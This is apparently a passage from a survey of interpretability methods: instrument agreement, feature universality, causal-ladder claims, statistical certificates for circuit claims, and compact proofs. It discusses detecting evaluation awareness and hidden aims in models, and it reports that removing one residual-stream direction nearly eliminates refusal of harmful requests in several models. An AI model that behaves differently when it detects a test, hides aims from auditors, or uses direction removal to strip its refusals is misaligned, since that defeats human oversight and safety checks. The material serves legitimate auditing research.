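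A third test would help because three tests in two groups supply 14 numbers for eight unknowns, and researchers could use some of the extra information to check for shared errors. But if all three tests share the same error, their results can still fit the model well.

No interpretability study seems to have used the Hui–Walter method. Researchers could try it on evaluation awareness by applying a probe and an NLA to a set of safety tests and a set of ordinary conversations. The false-alarm rates would probably differ between the groups, since the NLA's two false alarms in coding sessions both came from conversations about designing evaluations. The method also doesn't identify what the instruments detect. If both respond to exam-style questions, it will estimate how well they detect those questions, even if the researchers call this evaluation awareness.

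### When different networks have the same features

Robustness can also mean finding the same features in different networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in many networks. Their evidence came mainly from simple features in image models, such as edge and curve detectors. Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, a feature that appears in many networks is less likely to be an accident of one of them.

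However, most of these networks learned from similar material. Language models train on overlapping collections of text, and image models train on photographs that people chose to take. If most positive reviews on the internet are about comedies, several networks could learn the same mixture of praise and comedy. Edge detectors are more likely to be universal, because they efficiently represent almost any natural image. There is much less evidence that abstract features such as deception are universal.

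Huh and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from comparing image models with language models, which share less data. More capable language models tended to group items more like image models do. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and the researchers weren't sure whether to call that strong. Captions and photographs also both record what people found worth noticing.

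The instrument can also create convergence. SAEs find features for single words even in networks with random weights, so two trained networks could share thousands of SAE features without having learned anything in common. Researchers should first measure how many features match between a trained network and a random one, then count only the matches between trained networks beyond that number.

Agreement between networks is more informative when their training data differ in the respect being tested. To test whether a feature stands for praise or comedy, a researcher could train a second network on reviews in which the two vary independently. This evidence is least useful to an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden aim. The model may have acquired that aim through a quirk of its own training, so the aim's absence from every other network would not count against the description.

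## Claims settled by intervention or proof

Agreement between instruments can make a description more probable, but how much more depends on error rates that researchers seldom know. Researchers can instead narrow the claim until an experiment or a mathematical proof can settle it with a known risk of error. The result doesn't depend on how anyone found the description, but it covers only the claim as stated.

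### Stating the claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should specify three things when they make a claim about a network's internals:

- **The estimand** is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly, such as the change in a model's refusal rate when a certain direction is removed.
- **The intervention class** is the set of changes to the network that the test allows, such as adding multiples of one direction at one layer.
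- **The equivalence class** is the set of descriptions that the test can't tell apart.

For example, if all the honest statements in a sample are also formal, the test can't tell whether a feature represents honesty or formality.

The equivalence class has to be smaller for some purposes than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within the group. They do not settle which classes are small enough in practice.

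### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels. For refusal, the levels correspond to these questions:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | The accuracy of a probe |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often it refuses? | Refusal rates with and without the change |
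| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would changing them have made it refuse? | The same run with the change made and the background conditions held fixed |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A probe can predict refusal from activations that don't affect refusal, for example because an earlier layer's representation of harm causes both the activations and the refusal.

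An intervention's average effect also doesn't determine its effect on individual cases. If a change raises the refusal rate on 100 prompts from 50% to 60%, it may have turned 10 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 30 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers.

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. The researcher infers the background conditions from the actual run, makes the hypothetical change, and works out the new result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary activation swaps make the change but lack the model of background conditions that the other two steps need.

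Counterfactuals may be unusually easy to test in a neural network, because anyone can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and change only layer 5. This seems to work for questions about particular activations. It works less well for a question such as what the model would have written had it not recognized the tower, because someone has to decide which other contents of the layer should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when activation swaps amount to true counterfactuals as a topic for research.

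### How far published claims exceed their evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. They placed each method and claim on the causal ladder, counting "is decodable from" as observational, "causally affects" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) used wording that could imply a higher level than the method supported. In 76, the gap was one level, typically because researchers swapped activations and then wrote that a component "performs" a task. In the other 23, the gap was two levels, for example when researchers measured a probe's accuracy and then wrote that the model "encodes" something. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

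The exact figure depends on how one reads a few common words. "The circuit" may mean only the circuit that the researchers found. Counting 12 claims with such conventional wording as matching their evidence lowers the share to 47.0%. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem from the levels of the ladder, so classifying "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim mixes the two.

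Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial annotations. Seven models classified the claims independently, and their agreement on the gap was moderate (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. The result suggests that about half of the claims could mislead a reader who takes the wording literally. Joshi and colleagues caution that it is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

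### The cost of certifying a claim

He and colleagues instead ask how much evidence a precisely stated claim requires. They consider claims that some quantity is above a threshold, for example that swapping a certain group of attention heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. A certificate is a rule for deciding, after each trial, whether to stop the experiment and accept the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever accepting it is at most α, whatever mechanism the network has.

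The cost depends on the information distance D* between the real mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false:

D* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σ w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)]

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is a mechanism that falsifies the claim, and w_a is the share of trials that use intervention a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial gives for θ over θ′. The minimum selects the false alternative that is hardest to rule out. The maximum selects the most informative way to divide the trials between interventions. (Strictly, the minimum also covers mechanisms on the edge of the falsifying set.)

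He and colleagues prove that a certificate sure to assert a true claim needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, using the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 trials. Near the edge where the claim becomes false, D* shrinks with the square of the distance. Halving the distance therefore reduces D* to 0.0025 and raises the minimum to about 1,200.

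For a single group of heads that succeeds in a share μ of swaps, with a threshold τ, the formula becomes

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

If the threshold is 90% and the group succeeds 94% of the time, the minimum is about 293 trials. If it succeeds 92% of the time, the minimum is about 1,260. In one small recurrent network with these same gaps between success rate and threshold, the certificate that He and colleagues designed took a median of 1,280 trials for the four-point gap and 5,810 for the two-point gap, between four and five times the minimum.

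The certificate keeps a running score for the claim. In a simple version, the score starts at 1, and the researcher multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 (about 1.056) after each success and by 0.05/0.10 (0.5) after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 95%, the score grows and reaches 20 after roughly 180 trials. The full certificate combines such scores for several possible success rates and several groups of heads.

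Researchers more often test many groups on one batch of prompts and report any that score above the threshold. The best score is partly luck, so this can produce false claims. When the best group's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, the usual method produced a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificate produced no such claims in 3,600 simulated audits of language models.

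### When no amount of data helps

If D* is zero, the minimum number of trials is infinite. The two constructed systems described earlier, one with feedback loops and one without, show why.

The first system has four noisy units, each of which computes whether an odd number of the other three are active. The units are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit and reads an output unit two steps later.

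Rescaling a reliability p to 2p − 1 gives 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect unit. In the first system, the signal depends on all four units, with strength 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. In the chain, it passes through two copies, with strength 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. The output therefore matches the input in both systems with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%.

The claim under test is that the system has integrated information. This measure, which comes from a theory of consciousness, is how much causal power a system loses when it is divided in the least damaging way. He and colleagues use it as a hard case for measurement and don't defend the theory. Integrated information is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain.

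Suppose a rule used a million of these trials and accepted the claim 60% of the time for the recurrent system. The chain produces the same data with the same probabilities, so the rule would also accept the claim 60% of the time for the chain, where it is false. A certificate with α = 0.05 can therefore accept the claim at most 5% of the time for either system, however many trials it uses.

This holds only for that input, output and delay. The outputs differ after one step or three, and recording an interior unit quickly tells the systems apart. But for any delay chosen in advance, a feed-forward network with a new layer of units for each step can match any recurrent network of this general type.

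Partial internal access can fail in the same way. If an experimenter records only three units of a four-unit system, one step after each intervention, systems whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits, out of a possible 1.21, can produce identical data. Running more trials doesn't distinguish them, but recording the fourth unit or recording a step later does.

### Circuit size and its threshold

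He and colleagues define circuit size as the smallest number of components that, when swapped, make the model give the source input's answer at a rate above a chosen threshold. They measured it for the indirect object task in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture. The table uses a threshold of 90%.

| Model | Circuit size | Success rate of best circuit | Median trials to certify that this many heads suffice |
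|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 heads | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 343 | 2 heads | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 49 | 2 heads | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 777 | 2 heads | 95.6% | 656 |
| Seed 21 | 2 heads | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 81 | 2 heads | 97.5% | 391 |

All six models are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the task, so accuracy doesn't indicate circuit size. The number of trials needed for certification also can't be predicted from circuit size. Certifying that two heads are enough takes about 190 times as many trials for seed 343 as for seed 81, because the best pair in seed 343 only just passes.

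Circuit size can also make a small change in the network look like a reorganization. For seed 21, the success rate of the best pair of heads moved only between 93.7% and 96.3% during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 98%. But because the success rate crossed the 95% threshold twice, the circuit size rose from two heads to three and then returned to two.

A claim that the smallest sufficient group has exactly three heads combines two claims. Finding one group of three that suffices shows that three heads are enough, but showing that no smaller group suffices requires ruling out every single head and every pair, which takes much more work. Both claims apply only to the components tested, so they don't determine how many neurons or other parts the computation uses.

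### Audits of larger language models

Those costs come from models whose swap results He and colleagues had already tabulated. They then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which no such tables existed. The tasks were indirect object identification, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. Each audit went as follows:

1. A search looked for small groups of heads that carried the answer.
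2. A pilot test estimated how often swapping each group succeeded.
3. The researchers recorded their claims, candidate groups and predicted costs in a file.
4. They ran the certificate on new prompt pairs, with a real intervention for every trial.
5. They tested each certified group again on a separate sample.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 trials for each. The groups for all 220 certified claims also exceeded their thresholds in the separate sample. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range, which was meant to cover 80% of outcomes. A researcher can therefore often tell in advance whether a claim would take too many trials to test.

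The other three claims all concerned the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. Testing each one used the full budget of 200,000 trials without reaching a verdict. The most frequently tested groups succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time, so the claims may well be true even though they were not certified. If the real rate were 98.05%, certifying a claim would take a theoretical minimum of about 466,000 trials, more than twice the budget.

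The 220 out of 223 result shows that the certificates can confirm promising claims with a reasonable number of interventions. It doesn't show that nearly all published circuit claims are true, because the researchers registered only claims that had passed the pilot test by at least 0.2 percentage points. The certificates used 340,000 interventions, while the search and pilot tests used about 8 million.

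The audits also certified 118 claims that no smaller group was enough. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials. For 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which gave the exact size. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recalled capitals almost perfectly. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to do so, while the smaller and larger ones needed three.

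He and colleagues tested refusal in the same way. In the five models that usually refused harmful requests, they certified, using 120 to 200 trials per model, that removing some direction from the residual stream prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. Before the removal, these models refused between 65% and 91% of the 572 harmful requests in the test set. Afterwards, none refused more than 1.4%. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

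### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, without the small risk of error that a certificate accepts by relying on a sample of trials. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, but most networks have too many possible inputs for that. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used descriptions of a network's internals to write shorter proofs.

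Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. After studying one network, they said that it pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, so 63 gets about 40 times as much attention as 60.

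Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The description helps the researchers decide what to calculate, but the argument doesn't assume the description is correct. If the description fits a network badly, the guarantee is weaker but still valid.

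One proof checks the sequence 10, 40, 63, 20 indirectly, by checking simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 10, 63, 20 and 40, 40, 63, 20. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on all the relevant simpler sequences is provably right on the original too. A shorter proof also uses the finding that small numbers get little attention, so it can treat many of them together.

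| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller description | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about whatever the description leaves out. Proofs of similar length tended to guarantee more when the network fit the description more closely. A description can therefore be judged by how much it shortens a proof while keeping the guarantee high. This standard should also count against the unrestricted alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to a network. If checking a map means going through a lookup table of every input, the check saves no computation over running the network on those inputs.

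However, the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. A simple method bounds two terms separately and adds the worst cases, so it may assume that the same number in the sequence is small in one term and large in the other. The shortest proof in the table rules out some of these impossible combinations, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. A weak guarantee may mean that the description is poor, or only that nobody has found a good proof.

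Small errors are a more serious obstacle. A hundred random errors of size 1, positive or negative, typically add up to about 10, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest arguments about typical errors as a possible alternative, but these would not give a worst-case guarantee.

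Their networks had one layer and one attention head, and they could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later proofs with useful guarantees for modular addition and other group operations, in which more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes using crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that extend across layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for automated circuit discovery.

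*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) emphasizes that compact proofs can evaluate causal explanations from any other method. An auditor could therefore use a description from an unreliable verbalizer if someone could turn it into a proof. The main difficulty is stating what to prove, since a claim like "the model has no hidden aim" is not as easy to define for every sequence as "the network outputs the largest number."

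### From an effect to its meaning

A correct certificate can be uninformative. He and colleagues certified that removing some direction stops the smallest model, SmolLM2 360M, from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. But that model refuses only 6.1% of them without any intervention, so the claim would be true even if the removal had no effect. They acknowledge that the result is uninformative for this model.

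The scoring rule also limits what the refusal certificates show. A response counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A garbled answer or a refusal in unusual words would count as not refusing, so the certificates don't distinguish either from a helpful answer to the harmful request.

He and colleagues write that the models' refusals "depend on one direction". They certified that removing one of the candidate directions is enough to prevent most refusals under this test, but this doesn't show that it is the only refusal mechanism. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they certified one direction from layer 15 for removal and another from layer 16 for adding refusals.

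The choice of threshold can change even a simple description. When Qwen2.5 1.5B recalls capitals, one attention head is enough at a threshold of 50%, but two are needed at 90%. Both results are correct, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to call the size of the circuit.

The method also accepts components from other instruments, including learned subspaces and SAE features. Researchers could use it to certify the near-perfect IIA of the complex maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to language models with random weights. The certificate would be valid because the swaps have the predicted effect, but it would not remove the objection that the map, rather than the model, may be performing the computation.

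Researchers can turn some questions about what a direction represents into testable claims. Suppose a direction seems to represent harmfulness but might instead represent the style of prompts in safety tests. Researchers could collect harmful requests in ordinary language and harmless requests in the style of a safety test, then register a prediction about how changing the direction affects the model's responses to each group. A certificate could settle whether that prediction is correct, but someone has to think of the rival meaning before they can collect prompts to test it.
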